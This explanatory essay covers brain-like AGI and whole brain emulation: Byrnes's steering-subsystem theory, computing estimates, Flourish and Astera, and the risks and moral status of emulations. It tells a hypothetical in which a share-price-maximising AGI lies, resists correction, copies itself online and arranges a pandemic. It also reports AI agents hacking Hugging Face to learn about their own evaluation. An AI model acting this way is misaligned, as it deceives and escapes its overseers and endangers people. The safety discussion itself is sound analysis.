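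The brainstem has no concept of a biscuit tin, so to explain how it can react to the mere thought of one, Byrnes proposes circuits called Thought Assessors, which learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. If thoughts of the tin repeatedly come before the taste of biscuit, a Thought Assessor begins to respond to the thought alone, and the steering subsystem can act on that signal. Asterisk applies the idea to laughter. Babies laugh at tickling and peekaboo, which combine a hint of danger with safety, and older children learn to find the same combination in jokes. Researchers have found laughter circuits in rats by tickling them, but Asterisk describes the details of the theory as far from validated.

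### One method for the whole cortex

The learning subsystem would be easier to copy if it contained few learning methods. If the whole cortex uses one, a researcher who understands a small patch is most of the way to understanding the rest. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on LessWrong, traces the idea of a single method to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who observed that the cortex has a similar structure throughout. Byrnes describes the cortex as about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. Evolutionarily older parts have only three layers, but intermediate forms exist. He would expect such gradations from one method with different settings, not from two unrelated methods.

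Rewiring experiments suggest the same thing. Sharma and colleagues (2000) redirected nerve pathways from ferrets' eyes so that visual signals reached the part of the cortex that normally handles sound. This area developed the edge-detecting responses typical of visual cortex, and the animals could use it to see, though not as well as usual. Some blind people navigate by making clicks and listening to the echoes. Using brain scans, Thaler and colleagues (2011) showed that they process the echoes mostly in cortex that sighted people use for vision.

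These results show that much of the cortex can take on a new function, but they are weaker evidence that every patch learns in the same way. The ferrets' poorer sight may be due to crude surgery, as the LessWrong essay suggests, but it could also reflect a difference between auditory and visual cortex. The visual areas of people who navigate by echoes might suit the task because those areas were already specialised for locating objects.

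A further argument comes from the size of the human genome, which has about 20,000 protein-coding genes and holds at most 6 billion bits. The adult cerebellum alone has about 50 billion small neurons called granule cells, so even if the genome described nothing else, it would have only about an eighth of a bit per cell. Byrnes concludes that the exact connections of these cells are probably random. In fruit flies, the equivalent wiring differs even between genetically identical animals. If a circuit mixes its inputs at random, the circuit that receives its output has to learn how to interpret it.

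The gene count rules out a genetic blueprint that lists every connection, but genes can build complicated structures from short instructions. Flies are born with much useful wiring, and the untrained fly network described earlier could find its way to odours. So the gene count limits how much the genome can specify about the cortex, but it doesn't show that the cortex has just one learning method.

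The distribution of cell types is more specific evidence. In a 2023 study cited by Asterisk, Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This fits the idea that the brain evolved many special rules for steering and a more generic design for learning.

### Regional differences and built-in skills

The cortex differs considerably from region to region in the number and thickness of its layers and the shape of its cells. In 2016, Glasser and colleagues distinguished 180 areas. The main areas also lie in nearly the same places in everyone, which is easy to explain if genes give each one its own job.

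Byrnes accepts these differences but regards most of them as different settings of the same learning method. Engineers likewise use one type of network for text, images and robot control by changing its size, its data and what they train it to do. His main hypothesis does not require the cortex to be uniform, though, and he would still say it learns from scratch if 50,000 parts of it used 50,000 different learning methods. He doubts that they do, but if they did, his hypothesis could be true and building an AI from the brain's learning methods would still be an enormous task.

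Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker have supported a rival view called evolved modularity. They see the mind as a collection of specialised programs that evolved to solve particular problems, such as recognising faces, choosing mates and avoiding predators. On this view, learning mostly adjusts existing programs. If they are right, a builder might have to reproduce many separate mechanisms, and brain-like AGI would be much further away. Others take a middle position, in which evolution gives the cortex a useful starting point and experience improves it.

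Byrnes agrees that animals have many innate skills, but he thinks the steering subsystem produces them. Newborn babies provide a test, because if he is right, anything useful they do without learning must come from outside the cortex. Blumberg and Adolph claimed in 2023 that the cortex has no control over movements of the eyes, face, head and limbs at birth, and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. Other evidence is harder to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make them stick out theirs. Learning is also hard to rule out, because a three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds and babies may start learning in the womb.

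Byrnes is unsure how many neuroscientists agree with him, because few have asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. His confidence comes mainly from having assumed the hypothesis for years and found that it kept leading to good explanations. That is a decent reason to pursue it, though a flexible theory can explain a lot after the fact.

### How much a builder needs to know

Byrnes wrote in *"Intro to brain-like-AGI safety" series just finished* that understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI was "dramatically easier" than understanding it fully. He compared the easier task to knowing how to train an image-recognition network. Lillicrap and Kording found that people can train such a network without being able to explain the trained network.

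He also expects the brain's learning methods to be fairly simple, because people invented quantum mechanics, which is nothing like the problems their ancestors faced. He can imagine this ability coming from a method that relies on very general regularities, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of smaller things, but not from a huge collection of special-purpose tricks. A supporter of evolved modularity could reply that the physicists who invented quantum mechanics were trained and had centuries of mathematics to draw on.

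A builder would not have to understand every detail of the learning subsystem. If the layout of the cortex turned out to be complicated, she could copy it from published research. Some of that layout may be unnecessary, since infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage. She could also leave out the circuits for smell.

The program would also need a steering subsystem, but perhaps only a small one. Byrnes's tentative list of essentials includes curiosity and a drive to pay attention to people, language and technology. Artificial curiosity helped AI researchers build programs that could win *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that earlier programs had failed to beat. Curiosity alone might not be enough, because a program could go on finding deeper patterns in the shapes of clouds indefinitely. Software can already recognise human speech well enough to reward a program for listening to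 it. Both drives may matter only early in training. Once a system knows a lot about the world and has a goal, such as making a better solar cell, it will look for new information because it has learned that doing so helps.

The builder could omit hunger, fear of spiders and the instincts behind guilt and kindness. Byrnes points out that some highly capable people seem to lack the usual social instincts, so general intelligence does not depend on them. He therefore expects a system without those instincts to be ruthless by default.

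In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Byrnes argued that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", which current language models lack and which somebody will eventually discover. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.) He guessed that once a program based on this core did anything impressive and clearly relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence would take between 0 and 30 person-years of further research, or at most two years for a team of 15. He contrasted this with *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, in which the same step takes millions of person-years.

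The guess leaves out the work needed to get a program to that point, which Byrnes expects to be most of the total. He compares this to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to play as well as a skilled human is hard, but getting it to play far better takes little extra work. He also expects developers who had the main idea to fill any gaps from the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have already published. If so, a finding that looks useless to AI today could become useful years later, when it would be too late to withhold it.

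One objection is that if a simple method existed, somebody would have found it by now. Researchers have dozens of conflicting theories about the layers of the cortex, and none has led to a program that does what a cortex does. Byrnes sees this as a sign that something important remains undiscovered, but it also suggests that the discovery is very hard. He replies that even simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, can take a surprisingly long time to find, and that many mathematical proofs that look elegant in hindsight took great effort to discover. He expects language models to help in the search only as ordinary research tools, like search engines.

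A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Foom and Doom 1* cited a different objection from Beren Millidge, who works on both neuroscience and AI. Millidge thinks machine learning researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. If so, much of the core is already in use, and further brain research has less to add. Byrnes is in a small minority on this question. He estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect today's language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. If they do, the brain-inspired route could be redundant.

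### How much computing power it would take

Even a short program might need an impossibly large computer. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate how many operations per second would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020), he concluded that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. The 10¹⁵ figure is about a ten-thousandth of what Zanichelli and colleagues estimate for even a fairly simple human emulation.

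Carlsmith relied most on a count of the signals that pass between neurons:

(10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses) × (0.1 to 1 pulses per second) = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals per second

He allowed between 1 and 100 operations for each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought this would probably also cover learning and how each neuron determines when to fire. Slower chemical signals might be important, but he did not expect them to add much to the total.

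Carlsmith compared this with estimates based on the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. Scaling up an old estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second for a whole brain, while scaling up newer neural-network models of the retina gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith took the newer models as weak evidence that his main range was too low. But all these figures describe how much computation would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compared the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough but not whether a better design could use fewer.

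In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes argues that less computing power is needed. He accepts Carlsmith's method but thinks one operation per signal is enough, which makes 10¹⁴ operations per second more than sufficient. A high-end gaming graphics card could already do 8.3 × 10¹³. He also estimates that an adult brain holds at most about 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, far less than its number of synapses might suggest. He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC from January 2023 could run a human-level AGI. At about the same time, the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, 3,000 times Byrnes's figure.

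Byrnes expects a further reduction in the computing power needed, because a builder would write the learning method directly instead of simulating neurons. In 2025, he compared this to imitating old video game consoles. The Super Nintendo ran at about 3 megahertz, but imitating it perfectly on a PC required about 3 gigahertz, a thousand times as much. Programs that only played the games well ran on 25-megahertz machines. Byrnes suggests that the equivalent reduction for a brain could be a factor of 100, but says he gives no justification for that number.

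A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of the post objected that the graphics card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. Most synapses in the brain are silent at any moment, so the card would run a brain-like network much more slowly. This is a serious problem for the gaming PC estimate, but it matters less for a company with thousands of cards. The Fudan team had a similar problem with chips sitting idle until data arrived.

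The estimates above are for running a system that has already been trained. If the system needed 20 years of experience to learn, like a person, and one card could run it only at human speed, training on that card would take 20 years. Byrnes expects training to take perhaps a couple of weeks. Finishing in two weeks would require about 520 cards sharing the work perfectly, or about five if his factor of 100 is right. A university department could afford either number. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to train such a system once the method is known, and he sees little hope of controlling this training by monitoring large data centres.

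### Flourish and Astera

Two well-funded organisations are now trying to build AI from brain research. Flourish, whose $500 million funding round was mentioned earlier, was founded in 2025 by Reardon and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive. Jeff Bezos provided about a fifth of the money, according to Deutscher's summary of a report in Wired. The company plans to open its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and to study, among other things, cortical columns, which are small repeating structures in the cortex. Its approach therefore depends partly on the cortex being as uniform as Mountcastle described.

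Flourish says a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as the human brain to process information, and it hopes to cut that more than tenfold. It expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to release a model that keeps learning while people use it on their own devices. Reardon's previous company developed technology for a wristband that lets people control smart glasses with hand gestures. The product is impressive, but it isn't evidence that he can reproduce the cortex. Deutscher describes Flourish's plans but no results, and doesn't mention safety or whether the company will publish its findings.

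The Astera Institute has committed more money and explained its aims more fully. Astera (2025) announced at least $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for her work on how the brain represents faces. Her team will test the idea that the brain builds its picture of the world from basic elements, much as sentences are built from words. They plan to record the activity of many neurons, identify the elements and the rules for combining them, and then write new combinations into the brain to see whether they produce the predicted experience.

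In February 2026, McCaleb committed over $1 billion over the next decade to an AGI research effort that will work closely with Tsao's group (*Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, 2026). Dileep George, who leads the effort, came from Google DeepMind. At an earlier company, he built a system that could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots, from only about as many examples as a person would need. This was a success for brain-inspired design, but on a narrow task. Astera's *Understanding and engineering consciousness* sets out what the neuroscience programme aims to discover but lists no findings.

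Astera presents its approach as a way to make AI safer. McCaleb writes that nobody yet knows how to keep an AI's goals in line with human values when circumstances change, and suggests that systems based on the brain could be more naturally aligned with how people think and perceive. But a machine that thinks like a person could still lack concern for people. In Byrnes's account, an AGI's motives depend on its steering subsystem. Most of what McCaleb describes, such as memory, planning and learning from few examples, belongs to the learning subsystem. Tsao's programme does include the question of how the self acquires motivations, which is closer to what Byrnes thinks safety requires.

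Jeff Hawkins, who has also spent years trying to reverse-engineer the cortex, argues that a copied cortex would be harmless because, like a map, it would have no goals. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex alone. He argues that any useful AGI would have something in place of the steering subsystem, and that the AGI's safety would depend on what that was.

Astera intends to share its work widely. McCaleb argues that AGI will progress better if many groups work on it than if anyone keeps the insights secret. The neuroscience group says it will release its results, data, code and methods as it produces them, outside traditional journals, and wants to make them easier for AI systems to use. It would also be delighted for others to build on its ideas. If the programme succeeds, the knowledge will therefore spread, as premise 2 requires, without a leak or theft.

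Byrnes thinks the details of how the cortex learns would help people make AI more powerful but do very little to make it safe. He wishes everyone would stop trying to work them out until safety research is much further along, and he says relatively little about them in his own series.

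## What artificial minds could do to people

Byrnes wants research on the cortex to wait because of what a finished system might do. In *Challenges for safe and beneficial brain-like AGI*, he likens the arrival of such machines to "inviting a new intelligent species onto our planet". An emulated person would be more familiar, since they would remember a childhood and might have living relatives. A brain-like AGI could be dangerous because it might lack the motives that stop most people from hurting one another. An emulated person could be dangerous even with all of those motives, because they might gain more power than anyone has ever held.

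### A capable learner without human drives

People get their innate drives from what Byrnes calls the steering subsystem. In a brain-like AGI, a reward function would replace this subsystem and define which outcomes count as good for the learning system. Programmers would write this function as part of the source code and could make it whatever they liked. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, the preprint version of Byrnes's series, describes how to use such a program safely as an open technical problem.

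Byrnes thinks two innate rewards, described in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), do much to restrain people. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way when the friend is thinking about you. It makes people want others to like them, and in time they take pride in being honest or helpful even when nobody will find out. This is a hypothesis, and nobody has fully traced the circuits involved, but a builder could leave such drives out of a machine whether or not he has the details right.

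One example of what might happen then is Byrnes's altered upload, which has ten times the cortex and a single drive to raise a company's share price. Its makers would train it as a new mind using the emulation's design, so it would have none of the original person's memories or loyalties.

Elsewhere Byrnes tells a longer story about a machine with this goal. At first it makes good business decisions. It has learned that the price rises after strong sales, so it values strong sales, and then whatever leads to them. It needs this ability to work backwards from a goal in order to be useful. A robot building a colony on Mars would need the same ability to work out that it should look for a lubricant, because the oxygen machine needs a gear and the gear needs the lubricant.

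For a year or two the shareholders are delighted. Meanwhile the machine learns enough about stock exchanges to see that the price is a number in a computer, and that changing the number directly would raise it further than any product could. People would change it back, so the machine also has to plan how to stop them. It copies itself around the internet, earns money and hires freelancers, who unknowingly help to make a pandemic virus by doing small, unusual jobs such as mixing chemicals and posting them to someone else.

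The machine in this story seeks power only as a means to its goal, and it hates no one. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere, a tendency AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. A human executive might have the same idea, but most would drop it out of horror at the deaths or shame at having considered them. The machine would feel neither, and it would lie whenever lying helped. Getting caught would matter only if it lowered the price.

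According to a forum summary of *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes considers this tendency likely in capable agents that learn from rewards and care about outcomes, but not inevitable in every AGI. A system that also cared about how it acted, such as whether it kept its word, might reject a plan that would work. Nobody knows how to write a reward function that reliably produces such a system. Sympathy Reward alone could produce a machine that straps everyone to tables and gives them heroin to keep them in a state of pleasure.

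The programmers might well notice that their system was ruthless. Byrnes assumes they do, and that they ask him for help while the system is still in the laboratory. He expects other groups to build their own within a year or two, quite possibly within months, so one careful group could not prevent the danger alone. All this rests on reasoning about how the parts should work together, because no brain-like AGI exists to test it on.

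### Hawkins's reply

Hawkins, who compares the cortex to a map without goals, thinks fears of this kind come from a misunderstanding of intelligence. In *A Thousand Brains*, he defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. A hungry person's cortex can work out that one route to food follows a river and another crosses a field where tigers live, but it has no preference between them. Fear of the tigers comes from older parts of the brain. Hawkins argues that a machine without those parts would have no reason to seek power.

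He also argues that a runaway goal requires two unlikely things. The machine would have to accept its first instruction and ignore all later ones, which no designer would want. It would then have to control most of the world's communications, production and transport, or otherwise stop people from intervening. Society already guards against individuals who might try this, for example by requiring several people to launch a nuclear missile. Hawkins expects engineers to also add safeguards, like the system in his car that brakes for an obstacle whatever the driver does.

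Byrnes answers that nobody would build a cortex alone. Hawkins says that nobody would want to send robot builders to Mars and find them lying in the sun all day, so he too expects useful machines to have motives. Somebody therefore has to write the part that judges which of the cortex's ideas are good. If that part were itself an intelligent machine, it would need motives too, and the programmers would face the same problem again. So it has to be fairly simple, and Byrnes regards it as an open question what it should contain to make a robot want to build a Mars colony.

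The share-price story also shows how a machine could come to ignore instructions without anyone designing it to, since it would resist a new instruction if obeying meant a lower price. Hawkins's point about resources is harder to dismiss. Byrnes moves quickly from a clever executive to a pandemic, and the machine would have to succeed at each step despite people who might notice. How plausible that is depends on how much more capable than people the machine becomes.

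Hawkins may be right about a cortex that someone uses only as a map, but its owner could earn more by letting it act. A company whose AI only answers questions would have to compete with one whose AI runs the factory, and an AI that runs a factory needs goals.

### Copies of people

An unaltered emulation keeps its human drives, so the danger has to come from some other difference between it and other people. The main one is that an emulation is a file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware could start another copy, already educated and experienced. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper on whom to upload first, describes many copies thinking about the same problem, with perfect recall of their past thoughts.

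The copies could also think faster than people, and Hanson suggests that at least a million times human speed is feasible if energy and cooling are cheap. He assumes that a program could compute a neuron's firing in 10,000 cycles of the fastest known circuits. At a million times human speed, an emulation would experience a year in about 32 seconds. The Fudan simulation ran far slower than a real brain, so early emulations are unlikely to come near this speed. But much smaller gains would also matter. A hundred copies running at a hundred times human speed would do 10,000 years of work in a year.

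An emulation could also modify itself. It could make a copy, change something in the copy's brain, and keep or delete the copy depending on how it behaved. Each change might look like an improvement to whoever made it, but after several hundred, the latest version might approve of things that would have appalled the original. Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* that self-improving emulations might be much harder to predict than a safe AI designed from scratch.

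These abilities could concentrate power even if everyone began with ordinary values. A dictator needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, who sometimes refuse to cooperate. Copies of one loyal person could fill all those posts. Carl Shulman argued in a 2010 paper that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. An emulation might see its own deletion as a small loss if thousands of nearly identical copies would survive. Hanson is more sceptical that a single group would take over, because he thinks coordination is very hard. Copies that lived different lives would also gradually start to disagree.

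Ordinary values may not withstand that much power. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. He worries that a mind far more capable than everyone around it would have no such thoughts, because it could find lies nobody would ever detect. As a counterexample, he cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed pretty sane and humble. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time. He was writing about AGI with humanlike drives, but the worry applies equally to an emulated person with a million copies.

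So it matters a good deal who is uploaded first. *Uploading Brain into Computer* recommends someone of suitable age with no brain injury or mental disorder. These medical criteria are sensible, but they would not exclude a person who handles power badly.

Emulation might also be only a transitional stage. Salamon argued in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that it would not be "a stable resting point", though it might help people build safe AI. If emulations then developed a more capable kind of AI, society would have to survive two dangerous transitions. 80,000 Hours notes that the total risk could therefore be higher than if emulation had not come first.

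### Hanson's economy of emulations

Hanson describes in detail what a society full of emulations might look like, first in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and at greater length in *The Age of Em*. He argues that wages would fall to about the cost of running a copy. Suppose an emulated accountant earns $50 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. Anyone who starts another copy gains $48 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition brings the wage down to about $2, which is too little for biological accountants to live on.

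Emulations would soon outnumber biological people. Hanson expects the most common ones to be copies of adults suited to long hours of specialised work. Their lives might be hard or short, but he thinks most would still value them, because minds that wanted to go on living and copying themselves would come to outnumber those that did not. Natural selection would then act on human values much faster than before.

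Wages would fall, but total wealth should rise because the economy would have so many more workers. People who owned land or shares would own part of that larger economy. Hanson concluded that everyone could do better by accepting uploads, or at worst taxing them, than by trying to delay or segregate them.

But larger total wealth helps everyone only if everyone gets a share, and many people own little besides their ability to work. Taxes could support them, but biological people could keep collecting those taxes only if they held political power over a larger, faster-thinking population. Hanson also foresaw inequality among the uploads, including strong hierarchies in which some might seem like gods to others. And if employers mostly wanted copies of the few most productive workers, nearly everyone else would have no descendants in the new economy, even if they wanted the kind of immortality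 that emulation seems to offer.

### Why the order of discoveries matters

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, examined whether the transition to brain emulation could become catastrophic and how policy could make it safer. Countries might enter an arms race, each fearing that whoever gets emulations first will be able to strike first. Falling wages might also provoke violence against emulations. If emulations thought much faster than human leaders, those leaders might have too little time to negotiate.

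Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which scanning, neuroscience and computers become good enough for emulation. If computers came last, researchers would already have emulated small animals, and everyone would know that human emulations were coming. The first human emulations would need enormous machines, so there would be very few of them and they might run slowly. Their numbers would grow only as hardware got cheaper.

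If neuroscience were the last obstacle to brain emulation, powerful computers would already be widespread when somebody overcame it. If the cost of computing halved every two years, after 20 years the same money would run 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as many emulations. A participant in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, compared emulation to picking the lock on a store of another civilisation's technology, where years of getting better at lock-picking would yield nothing and then everything would come at once. Eckersley and Sandberg therefore thought emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, while computers were still slow.

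Sandberg (2014) roughly quantified the idea in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. He generated 100,000 possible futures from his own estimates of each step's difficulty and from past trends in computing. Hardware arrived last in 56% of them, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. He then calculated how many emulations a million dollars would run when the technology first worked. The number was never more than one if hardware came last. Otherwise, it was often below 1,000 but could reach billions, and the most extreme results exceeded 10¹⁶. Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take those extremes, and he warned that the model mostly reflects his own guesses. When he used a different computing dataset, neuroscience came last in 51% of the futures and hardware in 32%.

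The gradual arrival of brain emulation that Eckersley and Sandberg hoped for now seems less likely, because some AI clusters could in theory already run a simple model of a human-sized brain. If a simple model is enough, the computers are ready before the rest of what emulation requires, and each further year of delay makes the eventual jump larger. A slow arrival limited by hardware is now likely only if emulation needs far more biological detail than the simple models contain.

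Eckersley and Sandberg suggested, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Many scans would then be ready when somebody learned how to run them, so the first population of emulations would be larger. In Sandberg's model, developers might use a few brains as templates for many emulations if scanning came last. Starting with many different people should make it harder for one person's copies to dominate, unless a single company or government owned all the scans.

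The two suggestions are hard to follow together. If researchers scan brains early but understand them late, neuroscience may well be the last requirement for emulation to be met, which is when emulations could arrive most suddenly. The safest order would be to develop scanning first, then understanding, then computing power, but computing power is already well ahead.

It is also unclear whether researchers can make a working emulation without learning how the brain's algorithms work. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* describes a discussion in which Sandberg and Randal Koene, who also works on emulation, concluded that this might be possible. In that case, emulation research would not necessarily speed up AI much. Byrnes doubts that anyone can copy a brain without such understanding. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that even unfinished work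 would help AI developers. But it allows that if a company such as Flourish had already found the dangerous algorithms and not yet built an AI with them, an emulation project could add little danger and might be worth racing to finish.

### Attack, defence and openness

Much of the remaining risk depends on computer security. An emulation lives on a computer, so an attacker who broke in could delete the person without damaging the machine, then use the machine to run a copy of himself. That copy could help attack the next machine. If every copy captured one more machine each day, a single attacker would control more than a billion machines after 30 days.

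*Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a forum thread about the paper, mentions a scenario called "The Attacker Always Wins". In that scenario, a group that fears attack has a reason to attack first. Its rivals know this, so they may mistake even its defensive preparations for the start of a war. Emulation would then probably destabilise relations between countries. It would be relatively safe if people could reliably keep control of their own computers, because someone who wanted a million copies of an emulation would have to buy or rent the hardware, which would take time and money and be hard to hide.

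Eckersley and Sandberg therefore thought that if computers were secure, making emulation technology open would be safer and would also make it harder for one group to gain a monopoly. Openness might be more dangerous if nobody could secure the computers, because attackers would have the technology too. They saw some reasons to expect good security, so they tentatively favoured open science and open-source code.

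*Was the HuggingFace hacking incident scheming?*, a blog post that *The Impact of Running People on Computers* links to, reports that OpenAI's internal AI agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while trying to learn about their own evaluation. Hugging Face hosts other developers' AI models, which are large files on servers. A company that stored emulated people would keep them in much the same form, and attackers would have a stronger motive to break in.

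One successful attack does not show that attackers will always win. Defenders can use similar agents to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. But they have to repair every serious weakness, because an attacker may need only one. Eckersley and Sandberg warned about insecurity that is "deep and unavoidable", and finding out whether that describes computers in general will take years of experience with AI used for both attack and defense.

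The incident does make one part of the problem more pressing. A contributor to the forum thread argued that if other kinds of AI came before emulations, they would probably find it relatively easy to hack or enslave an emulated person. Other kinds of AI now look very likely to come first. The first emulated people would need protection from AI agents far more capable than those of 2026, and Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning favours keeping the code for a working emulation closed until someone can provide that protection.

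## Whether artificial minds could be harmed

Protecting an emulated person from hackers matters only if the emulation really is a person. There is more reason to think an emulation could be harmed than most other software, because its makers would copy a brain. A chatbot can complain of pain because its training text contains many complaints, whereas an emulated mouse would squeal because its makers had copied the circuits that make a living mouse squeal, along with whatever circuits make the living mouse feel pain.

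*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes Tyler Bancroft's argument that people must consider the possibility that a simulated brain is conscious. Bancroft reasons that consciousness comes from the brain, which processes information through the combined activity of its cells. Cells obey the laws of physics, so equations can describe them as precisely as anyone likes, and a computer can solve those equations. He was right to claim only a possibility, because some simulations reproduce what they simulate and others don't. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator really does add, but one that simulates a rainstorm makes nothing wet. Theories of consciousness disagree about whether a simulated brain could feel pain or only model it.

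### Organisation or living tissue

The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that anything with the same pattern of causes and effects as a brain, down to the level of neurons, has the same experiences. Suppose surgeons build a chip that responds to every input exactly as part of a woman's visual cortex does, then install it beside the original with a switch between the two. She looks at a tomato while someone flips the switch back and forth. If the chip produced an experience of blue where the neurons produced one of red, the tomato would keep changing colour for her. Yet the rest of her brain gets the same signals either way, so she would go on describing a red tomato. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that anyone could miss such a change, and concludes that the chip must produce an experience of red too.

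A sceptic can answer that she would give the same calm description whether or not anything had changed, because the chip sends the usual signals to the parts of her brain that notice and report things. If so, her failure to notice a change is weak evidence that nothing changed.

Another philosopher, Ned Block, thinks a mind like ours requires living tissue. In 2022, after a Google engineer called one of the company's language models sentient, Block said that the only systems we are sure are sentient process information by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back again. He thought it foolish to assume this was unimportant. An emulation releases no chemicals and only tracks numbers that represent them, so on this view even a perfect one might feel nothing. Block's argument is a good reason to doubt that an emulation would be sentient, but the systems we are sure about also share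 many other features, such as containing fat and water, and nobody has shown which of the shared features matter.

A third view, integrated information theory, ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another. Its originator, Giulio Tononi, applies this to the hardware, not the program. An emulation on an ordinary computer would then have almost no consciousness, while a chip wired like a brain might have a lot. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* similarly distinguishes simulations, which share only a mathematical structure with the brain, from duplicates, which work through the same causal processes. If this kind of distinction matters morally, a company could change whether its emulation suffers by moving it to a different kind of chip.

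In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar describes a view like Chalmers's as dominant and Block's as uncommon. He is more permissive than either and thinks only the relation between a brain's inputs and outputs matters. He accepts that a computer controlling a human body could have a mind even if it looked up each response in an enormous set of spreadsheets, as long as the responses matched a real brain's. If he is right, even a "lo-fi" copy trained on recordings of someone's behaviour might have experiences. On the dominant view, it might have none, whereas a true emulation would have whatever experiences the original had. Brain-like AGI is harder to judge, because its builders would copy the brain's learning methods but could leave out much of what makes people and animals suffer.

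Experiments have not settled the matter. In many of them, researchers show someone a picture and quickly follow it with another, so that the person is unaware of the first. They then compare the person's brain activity with activity in trials where the person did see it. But the second picture also disrupts the processing of the first, so the difference in activity may have little to do with awareness. Hakwan Lau and colleagues made this criticism in an analysis covered by The Brighter Side of News in *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* They argue that current methods may not measure consciousness, not that machines, fetuses or animals lack it.

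### How to treat an emulation that might suffer

Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes that people who do not know which theory is right should assume that "any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. Sandberg used to simulate neural networks for a living. One evening he switched off his office computer and realised that he was also deleting a network. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria under his feet, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about.

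Under the rule, if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems. Either measure would make an emulated mouse less useful for some of the research it was meant to take over, such as testing treatments for chronic pain.

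Sandberg's rule also applies to test runs. Minnick's team had to correct runaway activity in their simulated fly after its first odour. An emulated mouse would need many such corrections, and a run with the same kind of fault might be something like a seizure. The rule gives a fly little protection, because most regulations on animal research do not cover insects. A mouse would get more, though researchers are still allowed to harm living mice if they can justify it.

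Whether deletion harms an emulation is harder to judge. Sandberg says death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends someone's experience and identity. A backup changes the second reason, since an emulation that dies on Tuesday and is restored from Monday's copy loses only a day. Sandberg leaves open whether an emulated person could volunteer for a painful and lethal experiment if a backup would be restored afterwards. Someone would still have felt the pain, even though the restored copy would not remember it.

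Early copies of human brains would probably be flawed. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that if the software misses synapses when it reconstructs a brain, the copy could have missing or distorted memories, like a person with amnesia. Scanning would most likely have destroyed the original brain, so the original person could not carry on as before. Sandberg argues that if doctors may not let a biological person with the same injuries die, nobody may switch off the emulation either. Laboratories could end up caring for many emulated patients who had no realistic chance of a cure. He is unsure whether they could store such patients and try to make better versions.

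He also thinks that finding out whether software can suffer may require building a human emulation and asking it. But an accurate copy of a woman who says she is conscious would say so too, whether Chalmers or Block is right. The copy's answer would show that it was accurate, but wouldn't settle whether it was conscious. The answer might still persuade many people, which would matter for how the copy was treated.

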